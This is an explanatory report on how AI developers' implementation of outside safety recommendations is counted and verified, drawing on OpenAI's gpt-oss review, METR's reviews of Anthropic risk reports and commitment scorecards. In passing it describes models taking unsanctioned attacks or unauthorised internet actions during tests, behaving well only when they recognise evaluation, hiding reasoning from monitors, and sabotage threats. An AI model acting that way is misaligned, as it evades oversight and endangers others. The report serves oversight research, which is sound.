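# Tracking whether AI developers carry out external safety recommendations

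## What an outside safety recommendation is and what counts as carrying it out

An *external safety recommendation* is a specific change that an outside body asks an AI company to make in order to reduce risk. Companies that develop the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, let some outside organisations test their models and examine how they manage risk. These organisations often ask for changes, such as running one more test before release or writing down the point at which a model counts as dangerous.

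An AI developer can usually refuse an outside safety recommendation. If it agrees, the company itself usually tells the public what it did, and outsiders have few ways to check. Audit offices, accident investigators and United Nations committees have also long made recommendations to bodies they cannot command, and they have had to settle what "implemented" means and who decides. Their answers differ, so comparing one record with another requires first checking how each uses the term and who applied it.

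### The bodies that make recommendations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It takes no money from AI companies but uses their models free of charge. Apollo Research works on scheming, which *About Apollo* describes as the covert pursuit of misaligned objectives by advanced AI systems. It used to operate as a non-profit, but in January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which may earn profits but has a stated public mission. It said it would build safety products and continue evaluating models for AI companies.

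The British and US governments each have a body that tests AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release and, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, works with the companies to strengthen safeguards based on its findings. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for working with American developers against security risks, according to *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), published by its parent agency, NIST. It has since added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

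*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and proposes that each audit report include recommendations for fixing problems. It concluded that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist for the most advanced AI in December 2025. Most testers had the same access as ordinary users, and those who got more depended on the companies' goodwill. Some evaluators have since had deeper access, including six from Apollo Research in a four-month pilot with OpenAI.

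### Recommendations, promises, laws and findings

A *commitment* is something a company has promised to do. Commitments are easy to confuse with recommendations because companies' promises often include outsiders' ideas. For example, METR prototyped an approach in which developers tie their planned safeguards to the measured capabilities of their models, and many developers later adopted policies based on it. A company that ignores its own published policy breaks its word, whereas a company that openly declines a recommendation does not.

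Legal duties also differ from recommendations because a court or regulator can enforce them. Brundage and colleagues treat California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as regulatory texts, and want auditors to measure companies against the regulations that apply to them. A voluntary practice can become a legal duty. Testing before release was still voluntary in Britain in August 2026, but the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to rule out legislation, as eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported.

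Evaluation findings make up much of what testers publish. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software or services on which others rely) more often than earlier OpenAI models. This finding describes how a model behaves and may well warrant a response, but it doesn't specify a particular change, so nobody can later count it as implemented or not.

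Reports of security flaws fall in between. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen vulnerability reports from the British institute, which led to changes in the product, the enforcement of its rules or the training of its filters. The institute reported the flaws, and OpenAI decided how to fix them. An outsider can check whether a flaw still exists, but there may be no agreed instruction to compare with what the company did.

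### One recommendation from start to finish

In an invented example, an evaluator tests a company's coding agent in January. The agent is a program that writes and runs software with little supervision, and the evaluator finds that nobody could reconstruct what it had done on the company's servers. The evaluator recommends that the company log every command the agent runs there, keep the logs for 90 days, and have a staff member read, within one day, any command that an automatic filter flags. This wording settles much of what would count as compliance. If the evaluator had asked only for "better oversight of agents", neither side could later show whether the company had complied.

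In February the company agrees to a reworded version of the recommendation. It will log the commands and keep the logs for 30 days, and it says that staff will read flagged commands "promptly". If it does these things, it can truthfully report that it did everything it agreed to, even if it falls well short of what the evaluator asked.

Young (2024), in *Transmittal of Revised OMB Circular A-50, Audit, Inspection, or Evaluation Follow-Up*, required US federal agencies that agree with a recommendation to state what they plan to do and by when, and agencies that disagree to give their reasons. Under these rules, a recommendation generally counts as "resolved" once the agency and auditors agree on what action to take or, if they disagree, once the agency's management has made its own decision, which may be to do nothing. A recommendation can therefore be resolved even if the agency has not acted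 on it. To separate agreement from completion, the inspectors general who oversee US aid to Ukraine use the label "open and resolved" in Ukraine Oversight's *Recommendations Tracker* for recommendations that an agency has agreed to act on but has not finished carrying out.

In March the company in the example adopts a written logging policy. It turns on logging for half of its servers in May and the rest in July. In September it assigns someone to read the flagged commands, which that person does about once a week. A spokesman could say in any of these months that the company had implemented the recommendation, and could cite a step it had actually taken.

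By September the company has done some, but not all, of what was recommended, which is called *partial implementation*. It has not done the longer storage or the daily reading, the parts that cost money every month. If the company deliberately chose the cheap or visible parts to gain credit while avoiding the costly ones, this is *strategic partial compliance*. From outside, it looks the same as a project that is running late.

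*Verification* means checking a claim of implementation against evidence that the claimant did not select alone. Brundage and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true, but the stricter condition matters in practice. If the company chooses ten sample logs to send, the evaluator learns only that those ten logs exist. If the evaluator picks ten days at random and asks for the logs from those days, they can also infer something about the other days.

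Often the company alone decides whether a recommendation counts as implemented, which is called *self-classification*. A *follow-up grade* is the recommending body's rating of the company's response or action. That body may grade without verifying anything, because it may have only the company's own account. Even in the US federal system, much of the checking is internal. Under Circular A-50, an official from the agency itself should confirm that reported actions are complete and should coordinate with the inspector general "as appropriate".

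*Closure* is the decision to stop tracking a recommendation, whether or not anyone carried it out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, separates the two cases with the labels "Closed-implemented" and "Closed-not implemented", which GAO's *Recommendations* explains to users of its public database. An earlier GAO report on the Department of Defense defines the labels. A recommendation stays open while the department has acted on only part of it. It closes as implemented when the department has done all of it or has met its intent without following it to the letter. It closes as not implemented when the department does not intend to act, or when circumstances have changed and the recommendation no longer applies.

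The recommendation about the coding agent could close in any of these ways. The evaluator might decide that weekly reading is near enough to the recommendation's intent, a judgement in which a friendly reviewer can be generous. Or the company might retire the agent in October, and the recommendation would close without being carried out. Other bodies use "closed" differently. In the Ukraine tracker, it means that the agency has done enough to meet the recommendation's intent, so the counts of closed recommendations there and in GAO's database measure different things.

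None of this shows that the change made anything safer. The filter might miss the dangerous commands, or the person reading them might approve everything. The evaluator would have to test the agent again, perhaps by having it attempt something forbidden and seeing whether anyone noticed. The British institute did this kind of testing with OpenAI's safeguards, attacking them again after each round of repairs. According to OpenAI, the institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and attacks that worked against the whole system had become hard to find by the end. This is better evidence that the changes worked than a list of completed items, although the public account comes from OpenAI.

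*Attribution* is a separate matter. It means showing that an action would not have happened without the recommendation. NIST wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had made security improvements "as a result of" CAISI's research and evaluations. That claim is easy to believe for a flaw that the company did not know about until the testers found it, but it would be much harder to defend for the logging system if the company's engineers had already planned one the previous autumn. According to *Implementing GAO Recommendations and Audit Follow-up*, GAO asks agencies at least once a year how far they have implemented its recommendations and whether any benefits can be attributed to its work.

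### How one record gives several rates

An *implementation rate* is the number of recommendations implemented divided by a stated total, so it depends on which total is used. Suppose the evaluator in the example made 20 recommendations and the company accepted 12. The evaluator obtained enough evidence to assess 10 of those 12, and found that the company had fully carried out nine and partly carried out one. Counting only the nine, the implementation rate is 45% of the recommendations made, 75% of those accepted, or 90% of those assessed.

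| Total used | Calculation | Implementation rate |
|---|---|---|
| All recommendations made | 9 of 20 | 45% |
| Recommendations accepted | 9 of 12 | 75% |
| Recommendations assessed | 9 of 10 | 90% |

All three figures are correct. The company could also count the partial case and announce that it had "addressed" 100% of the recommendations the evaluator assessed. It could raise the second figure by accepting fewer difficult recommendations, without doing any more work.

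The same thing happens with real records. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* gave GAO's figures for 1,122 recommendations concerning the Department of Defense from 2014 to 2017: 41% were implemented, 53% were still open and the rest were closed as not implemented. The implementation rate is 41% if all recommendations are counted, but about 87% if only those GAO had closed are counted. The department had implemented 26% of the 68 recommendations that GAO gave high priority, so a single overall rate can also hide a weaker record on the items that matter most.

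An implementation rate is hard to interpret without the total number of recommendations and the period it covers. GAO noted that the newer a recommendation was, the less likely the Department of Defense was to have carried it out. Overall, GAO reports that agencies implement about 75% of its recommendations over a four-year period. This is consistent with the 41% for Defense, because many of those recommendations were less than four years old.

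### How far companies resemble governments

Most of the long records of follow-up concern governments and their agencies. These records are informative about AI companies because the companies, like governments, can usually refuse a recommendation, care how a refusal looks, and hold most of the evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that require outside assessors to submit their publications to the company for written approval. OpenAI gives confidentiality and factual accuracy as the reasons. Even government testers leave much of the reporting to the companies. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* refers readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own posts for what the testing changed, and NIST does the same.

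Governments have also dealt for longer with parties that may cheat. Brundage and colleagues use "treaty-grade verification" to mean checks that would still work even if the audited party took every opportunity to deceive. They point to arms control agreements, with their inspections, as a precedent, but judge that the highest levels of assurance are not yet feasible for AI companies.

The clearest difference between governments and AI companies is speed. Circular A-50 gives federal agencies up to 180 days just to settle their response to most recommendations. When OpenAI asked outsiders to review its tests of the gpt-oss model, it limited them to recommendations it could implement in 14 business days, according to METR. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks because companies keep changing the system. A reviewer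 who came back after four years, as GAO usually does, would probably find that the product no longer existed. But a company's management can order a change that a government would need legislation and a budget to make, so a low implementation rate may reflect inability more often in governments than in companies.

Unlike a ministry that reforms its prisons, an AI developer also has competitors. If it delays a release for another round of tests, it may lose customers to a company that does not. Brundage and colleagues see this danger in auditing generally, because the responsible companies bear the costs if only some take part. Competition therefore gives a company a reason to favour recommendations that it can carry out without delays.

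Courts have not settled what counts as reasonable care in deploying advanced AI, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that a favourable audit could help a company show that it had behaved responsibly. By the same logic, a written recommendation that the company declined could help someone who sues it after an accident. The company's lawyers might therefore urge it to comply, or they might prefer that outsiders keep their advice vague or unwritten. Governments face lawsuits too, but the threat of damages probably matters less to a state answering a UN committee than to a company answering an evaluator.

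For these reasons, a government's implementation rate is a poor predictor of an AI company's. The government records are more useful for showing what happens to reported figures when the body under review both holds the evidence and decides what counts as done.

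## Recommendations to AI companies whose outcome is on record

One of the fullest public records of an outside review at an AI company concerns gpt-oss, a pair of models OpenAI released in August 2025. OpenAI and one of the reviewers, METR, each counted how many recommendations the company had carried out, and their counts differ. METR has also reviewed a series of reports in which Anthropic assesses the risks of its own models. Those reviews don't include a count of the recommendations Anthropic carried out, but readers can follow some of METR's requests from one report to the next.

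### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI released gpt-oss with open weights, so anyone can download the models, run them and retrain them. After such a release, the company cannot add safeguards or withdraw access, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Before the release, OpenAI therefore simulated an attacker by training the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with unsafe requests, and then training it further on biology and on hacking exercises. The company wanted to know whether the resulting model would reach "High" capability, a danger level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not.

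OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received an early draft of a paper on the experiments, unpublished details of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, an earlier model that OpenAI had retrained in a similar way. They also had a one-hour session with the paper's authors.

The three reviewers submitted 22 recommendations. OpenAI reported that it had acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had labelled high urgency. The implementation rate is therefore 50% overall, 75% for the urgent items and 20% for the other ten.

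METR published its own account in October 2025. It had made 17 of the recommendations and classed six of them as high urgency. METR wrote that OpenAI had counted nine of the 17 as incorporated, but METR's table lists eight. The model card gives only combined totals for the three reviewers, so someone reading only the card could not have noticed the difference.

The published numbers are inconsistent in another way. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made five between them. But if METR labelled six of the 12 urgent items, the other two reviewers must have labelled six, one more than they made. OpenAI may have split one recommendation into two, or the two sides may have applied the urgency label differently. Outsiders cannot check this by matching the items one by one, because neither document contains all 22.

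METR described what happened to each of its six urgent requests. Several concern ProtocolQA, a test in which a model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure and say how to fix it.

| What METR asked for | What METR found afterwards | METR's mark |
|---|---|---|
| More checks on ProtocolQA | An earlier version had overstated performance; OpenAI used a corrected version for all models | Implemented |
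| Training data that more closely resembles ProtocolQA | OpenAI added laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors | Implemented |
| Plots showing how biology and hacking scores rise with more computation at test time | OpenAI provided them for one test | Implemented |
| A statement of the money, skill and data that a poorly resourced attacker would have | OpenAI defined its assumptions in the paper | Implemented |
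| Figures on how often the model refused, before and after retraining | OpenAI published several graphs and described the training | Implemented |
| Clear criteria for "High" capability, with reasons for them and for using ProtocolQA | OpenAI explained the use of ProtocolQA but published no clear criteria | Partially addressed |

METR graded at least one row generously. It had asked for plots for both biology and hacking, found them for only one test, and still counted the request as implemented. OpenAI wrote that it had added plots for both. A stricter grader would have called this partial implementation and reached a count of seven of 17, so METR's count also depends on judgement.

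METR also broke down its counts by type of request. "Elicitation" means getting a model to show the most it can do, for example through better training or more attempts at a task.

| Type of recommendation | High-urgency items implemented | All items implemented |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 4 of 4 | 5 of 7 |
| Additional evaluations | 1 of 1 | 2 of 6 |
| Mitigations | None made | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
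| Total | 5 of 6 | 8 of 17 |

OpenAI carried out most of the requests to improve experiments it was already running, and a third of the requests for further evaluations. New tests may take more time, which would explain the difference, but the numbers are very small and METR did not publish how much time each item took. Urgency seems to have mattered more. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented five of the six urgent items and three of the other 11. OpenAI may have followed the reviewers' priorities, or METR may have labeled as urgent the requests that a company could meet before a release.

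### The criteria for "High" capability

The one urgent item that METR marked as partial would account for the difference between nine and eight. OpenAI listed it as implemented, writing that it had clarified the criteria, edited the paper, kept ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment and rerun its model o3 on that test. METR agreed that OpenAI had explained what ProtocolQA added, namely a measure of error detection that the other tests lacked. But METR had also asked what results would make a model "High", and OpenAI had not published an answer.

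The answer matters because o3 was already close to the "High" threshold. METR noted that o3 had scored above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. It therefore qualifies as "High" if beating the experts on three tests is enough, but not if a model has to beat them on all four. OpenAI published expert scores for individual tests, including a median of 42% and a consensus score of 54% on ProtocolQA, but a reader also needs to know how the company combines them.

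OpenAI told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. This is consistent with the Preparedness Framework, which provides for an overall judgement on the evidence. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. Pre-registration means fixing a standard before seeing the results, so that nobody can change it afterwards to get the answer they want. OpenAI did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them, so METR had to take the company's word that they existed and had not changed.

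OpenAI's classification of "implemented" is hard to defend for a request for clear criteria when the reviewer who made it still could not see them. The classification has some basis, since the company had done one of the recommendation's several parts and edited the text on another. METR also conceded that a fixed public rule can become outdated when new tests arrive. As a compromise, it suggested that the company update its thresholds regularly but show them to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation that uses them.

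### Refusals and the limits of the review

OpenAI publicly explained why it declined three recommendations, all of them high urgency. One was to run every evaluation with best-of-N scaffolding, which is software that has the model try a task several times and keeps the best attempt. OpenAI said it had done part of this elsewhere and expected little from repeating all the tests.

Scaffolding also appears on the list of implemented recommendations, where OpenAI wrote that it had tried a similar method, "Best of K", in its hacking evaluations. The reviewers may have made two separate requests. Or they may have made one broad request, which OpenAI carried out only for hacking, and OpenAI listed that part as implemented and the rest as declined. The model card does not include the reviewers' original wording, which would settle the question.

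OpenAI's second refusal was to a reviewer who wanted it to drop the ProtocolQA test from its danger thresholds because the test covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test gave a signal it could not get elsewhere, and that wider changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. Another reviewer, METR, was asking for more checks on ProtocolQA and for training data that resembled it. Requests can conflict in this way, so a company with several reviewers may be unable to satisfy all of them, and an implementation rate below 100% does not prove bad faith.

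The last of the three was a comparison with closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service. It would have estimated how much an attacker could gain by using an open model whenever a closed one refused to answer. OpenAI thought it would learn little from the comparison, because its closed models already answered nearly all of the harmless stand-in tasks used in such tests.

According to its own totals, OpenAI declined another eight recommendations, none of them labelled as urgent. The model card does not include the text of these recommendations or the reasons for declining them. OpenAI did give METR its reasons for not adopting some of METR's recommendations, but the public cannot judge those reasons.

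OpenAI had already restricted what the reviewers could recommend. Besides the limit of 14 business days, recommendations had to concern catastrophic risk and either better elicitation or further evaluations. An earlier version of the guidelines had also allowed mitigations, meaning measures that make a model less dangerous, but OpenAI removed them. METR suggested a mitigation anyway, as a low priority, and OpenAI did not adopt it. METR did not review whether OpenAI should release the weights. The 22 recommendations were therefore almost entirely about measuring danger, and carrying out all of them would not have made the model safer unless the new measurements had changed the decision to release it.

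METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR wrote that its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI asked for one material edit. METR had mentioned differences between the published paper and the earlier draft in its passage on the "High" criteria. OpenAI regards the content of drafts as confidential, and METR removed the reference. The request may have been an ordinary application of the agreement. But the public account of the one urgent item on which the two sides disagreed now lacks a comparison of the text before and after the recommendation, which is the most direct evidence of what changed.

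### METR's first review for Anthropic

In its risk reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. The first report, a pilot on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later disaster. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed several of Anthropic's arguments.

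The best documented change began when METR sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out incriminating reasoning while still acting on it. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on this text. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

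This change is unusually easy to attribute to METR, because Anthropic had already given one answer and changed it after METR pressed the point. METR had also proposed that Anthropic avoid unnecessary pressure of this kind in future, and welcomed the steps Anthropic suggested for later models. Checking whether Anthropic kept that commitment would require examining how those models were trained.

METR also recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted evidence on how far Opus 4 had advanced beyond an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. The final report mentioned that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods. So Anthropic did what METR had asked. METR could not directly verify the estimate. To check the company's other answers, it could interview only one employee, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies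 in that interview.

Many other changes happened in private. METR and Anthropic exchanged drafts from August to October 2025. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published version lists nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the issues in the published version were new, so the drop of 11 does not show how many Anthropic fixed. METR wrote that the company had addressed many of its points, including recommendations, but did not publish a list of them.

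### What happened in the next reports

METR made several requests for future reports, including that they test how well a model can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. A model that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. METR thought Anthropic had been too confident in ruling this out for Opus 4, because a model might learn to recognise tests without ever writing that it had done so.

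METR (2026) returned to the same problem in the next review, in March. Its main disagreement with the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. It recommended a deeper investigation of this and of misaligned reasoning that a model disguises. METR had raised both concerns in October, so it evidently still considered them unsettled five months later.

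In a broader risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic recorded how often variants of its models mentioned that they were being tested, and it referred to earlier evidence on awareness that models do not put into words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August includes a section headed "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" among its limitations. By then the company had at least accepted the concern as a limit on its own argument, but that takes much less work than the investigation METR had recommended, and a follow-up grade should distinguish the two.

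In October METR also asked Anthropic to develop harder tests. It expected models to become capable of tasks that take a person tens or hundreds of hours, and it wanted ways to show what such models still could not do. In February Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one of its internal research tests, and that it hoped to develop new methods. In the meantime it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic did not yet have an adequate replacement when it needed one, whether because it had tried and failed to build harder tests or because it had put the work off.

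Anthropic seems to have done more to address a criticism that METR had not phrased as a recommendation. In October METR objected that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, chiefly corrupting safety research and poisoning the training data of later models. The February report has a passage on each that explains what the model would have to do and why that would be hard. These passages answer the objection in substance, but they do not mention METR, and Anthropic might have added them anyway.

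METR's October suggestions to Anthropic included exploring the removal of discussions of scheming strategies from its training data and making more predictions about a model's performance in advance. METR's next full review, in May 2026, covered a different risk and did not follow up on either suggestion. It has no section on earlier recommendations, whereas an audit office would normally keep a recommendation open until someone decided to close it.

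### A review of changes that had not yet appeared

The May review concerned the risk that AI might automate research and development, especially AI research. Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 relied largely on its staff survey. The central question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest probability that employees could choose was "less than 50%", so an employee who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 49% chance would have given the same answer.

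Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly said this. An accurate summary would have been that, after follow-up, 15 participants put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered.

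METR recommended a larger sample, finer answer options, more neutral wording and a better description of how much access participants had to the model. It also asked for evidence that might give earlier warning, such as spending on AI research or the efficiency of algorithms over time. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and months of use without any credible report of automated research.

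METR then published two versions of the review. The original covers Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April 2026. METR deleted one significant and one minor issue from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to make two edits: a correction about the missing answer, and the word "modest" in the description of the improved tools.

In effect, METR closed the two items before Anthropic had carried them out. METR was open about this, recommending that people read the original and promising another review if the revised report contained changes that materially affected its opinions. METR's list of posts, *Updates*, shows no further review of the February report up to 5 November 2026. This is consistent with Anthropic having made the edits as expected, but also with Anthropic never having made them and METR not having gone back to check. A dated note confirming the two edits would have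 resolved the question.

METR had used the same arrangement in March, publishing one review of the sabotage report it received on 11 February and another of a version dated 3 March. It again expected the public report to resemble the later version. Publishing both reviews has a clear advantage over the gpt-oss account because readers can see which criticisms METR withdrew and why. Someone still has to compare the final public report with what METR expected.

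The survey recommendations are harder for outsiders to track. METR saw the questions only because Anthropic shared them privately, so the public would need both the old and new questionnaires to judge whether the wording had become more neutral. It is easier to trace what happened to one of METR's broader objections, made in May, that Anthropic was wrong to consider only full automation because AI that ran all the experiments under human direction could already speed up progress enormously. Anthropic discussed partial acceleration in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

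METR's criticism may have contributed to that change, but Anthropic had other reasons to make it. Its models had become more capable, and the August report also introduced a new threshold for automated AI research. By November the dispute was no longer about the survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models covered was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. When both the standard and the models change between reviews, an old recommendation can become irrelevant before anyone has decided whether the company carried it out.

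### Testers, incidents and the choice of cases

The British AI Security Institute's work on OpenAI's safeguards also has a recorded outcome, but it produced reports of flaws, which do not belong in a count of recommendations. The institute did test the safeguards a second time, a step that the reviews of Anthropic's reports mostly lack.

After an incident, a company may act before anyone has made a recommendation. On 4 August 2026 the British institute reported that Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described changes the company had made over the previous month in response to this and another incident, and announced plans for an independent review by METR. METR could claim credit for a measure it recommended only if it had a dated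 record of what Anthropic had done before the review began.

An outside organisation can sometimes check a company's account with another outside organisation. During the 2025 sabotage review, Anthropic allowed METR to speak with Apollo Research about what Apollo had seen when it tested an early version of Opus 4. This gave METR a source on the early model besides Anthropic's own staff, although METR needed Anthropic's permission for the conversation. Anthropic also gave METR evidence about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions and what the company had done about it.

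The companies heavily influenced which of these cases exist. They decided to let the reviewers in, supplied most of the evidence and, in the gpt-oss case, defined which recommendations were in scope. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, had the power to request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not used it when the report came out. METR later reviewed two sections of that report.

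The terms of publication also affect what the public sees. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's entire May review but did not. It also let METR state throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would at least have left a noticeable gap. Anthropic had the same power over the October review of the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, wrote that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change. They also called the review relatively lightweight because they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

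A reviewer with more access may be able to publish less of what it learns. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data and then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. If a future recommendation rests on such evidence, METR may be able to check whether Anthropic has followed it, but everyone else will have to rely on METR.

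These cases involve only two companies, and METR was the reviewer in nearly every one. They are not a random sample, so OpenAI's 50% is not a reliable estimate for the industry, or even for OpenAI's other reviews. A company that never invites a reviewer has no refusals on record, so it can look better than one that publishes 11 refusals.

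## Public scorecards of AI companies

Outsiders can score a company without its permission by checking its public documents against a fixed list of questions, so scorecards can include companies that have never given a reviewer access. Most existing scorecards cover commitments, or practices that the scorers consider desirable, rather than one reviewer's recommendations to one company. The same method would work for published recommendations, but in either case the companies being scored write most of the evidence.

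### From a promise to a score

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, used the commitments' own wording to split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, because some were too broad to mark as simply kept or broken. For example, the commitment to empower trust and safety teams, advance safety research and privacy, and protect children became four indicators.

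The researchers then wrote a test for each indicator. A company "empowers" its trust and safety team, for example, if its documents identify such a team and show that it has adequate resources or the authority to address risks. For each of the 16 companies, the researchers looked for documents the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. They gave one point if they found enough evidence and zero otherwise. Two people independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole group settled any disagreements.

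The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Every company had reported what its model could do, which also helps sell the model. None met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology.

Scoring the yes-or-no questions still required judgement. The two scorers at first agreed on 76% of the pairs, whereas two people guessing at random would agree on about half. The scorers were also lenient where the wording was vague. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A point may therefore mean only that a company took some step in the right direction.

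### What a zero means

A zero means that the scorers did not find enough public evidence. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done what it promised without publishing the details. The difference matters most for the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy, because a company that guards its weights well has a reason not to reveal how. The average score for this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

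The 17% comes from the paper's abstract, while its results section gives 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which is listed at zero in the text but has all three points for weight security in the tables. The other companies earned eight of the 48 available points, or 17%, and Palantir's three would raise the total to 11, or 22.9%. Both figures are low, but small differences between averages like these mean little.

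Companies can also score highly on a commitment that doesn't apply to them. Scores for the commitment on watermarking, which means marking AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them, averaged 92%. Half the companies made no models that generate audio or images, but most of them still got full points. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%.

### Disputes over the scores

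Companies could fairly object that they promised to act, not to publish proof. Wang and colleagues accept that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required publication. They also accept that security may justify some silence and that a company may not be free to reveal what it has shared with a government. But they argue that companies making high-profile public promises should expect the public to judge them on what they disclose. They add that at least one company met each weight-security indicator, so the others could probably say more without endangering their models. This is a good argument for more disclosure, but it doesn't show that a silent company has done nothing.

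Some companies had published accounts of how they kept the commitments, and the scorers disagreed with parts of these accounts. Salesforce cited a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, but it got no point because it had not said that the programme covered its AI systems, as the commitment required. Meta said it had fulfilled the commitment on information sharing by publicly releasing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. The scorers counted this only as public reporting, because they wanted companies to share more than they had already made public.

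The scorers' judgment of Salesforce was better supported than their judgment of Meta. The White House text asked companies to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments", which does not clearly rule out publication. The researchers released a justification and references for every score, so readers can at least judge for themselves.

Another objection is that some commitments did not suit every company. Companies that mostly do not develop models had little reason to report on how they protected model weights. The researchers agreed and recommended that governments tailor future commitments to each company or to its role in the industry.

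### Trackers of the Seoul commitments

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a framework for evaluating and managing severe AI risks, and four more joined later. Outsiders can check this promise more easily because the framework is a public document. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 signatories that published one and six that had not. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI. The implementation rate is 60% if neither counts and 70% if both do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that eight of the 20 had failed to honour the commitment, which matches METR's list only if IBM and Samsung count as failures.

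The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, regularly publishes a scorecard of AI companies. In July 2026, more than two years after the summit, its *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recorded no published framework from two signatories, Mistral and Z.ai (Zhipu AI on METR's list).

Publishing a framework is only part of what the companies promised. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found that most of the original 16 had not fulfilled every component, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The Midas Project named Meta and xAI among them, though both are on METR's list of companies with published frameworks. Both trackers can be right, since METR lists companies that have published a document, while the Midas Project checked for everything the document was supposed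 to contain.

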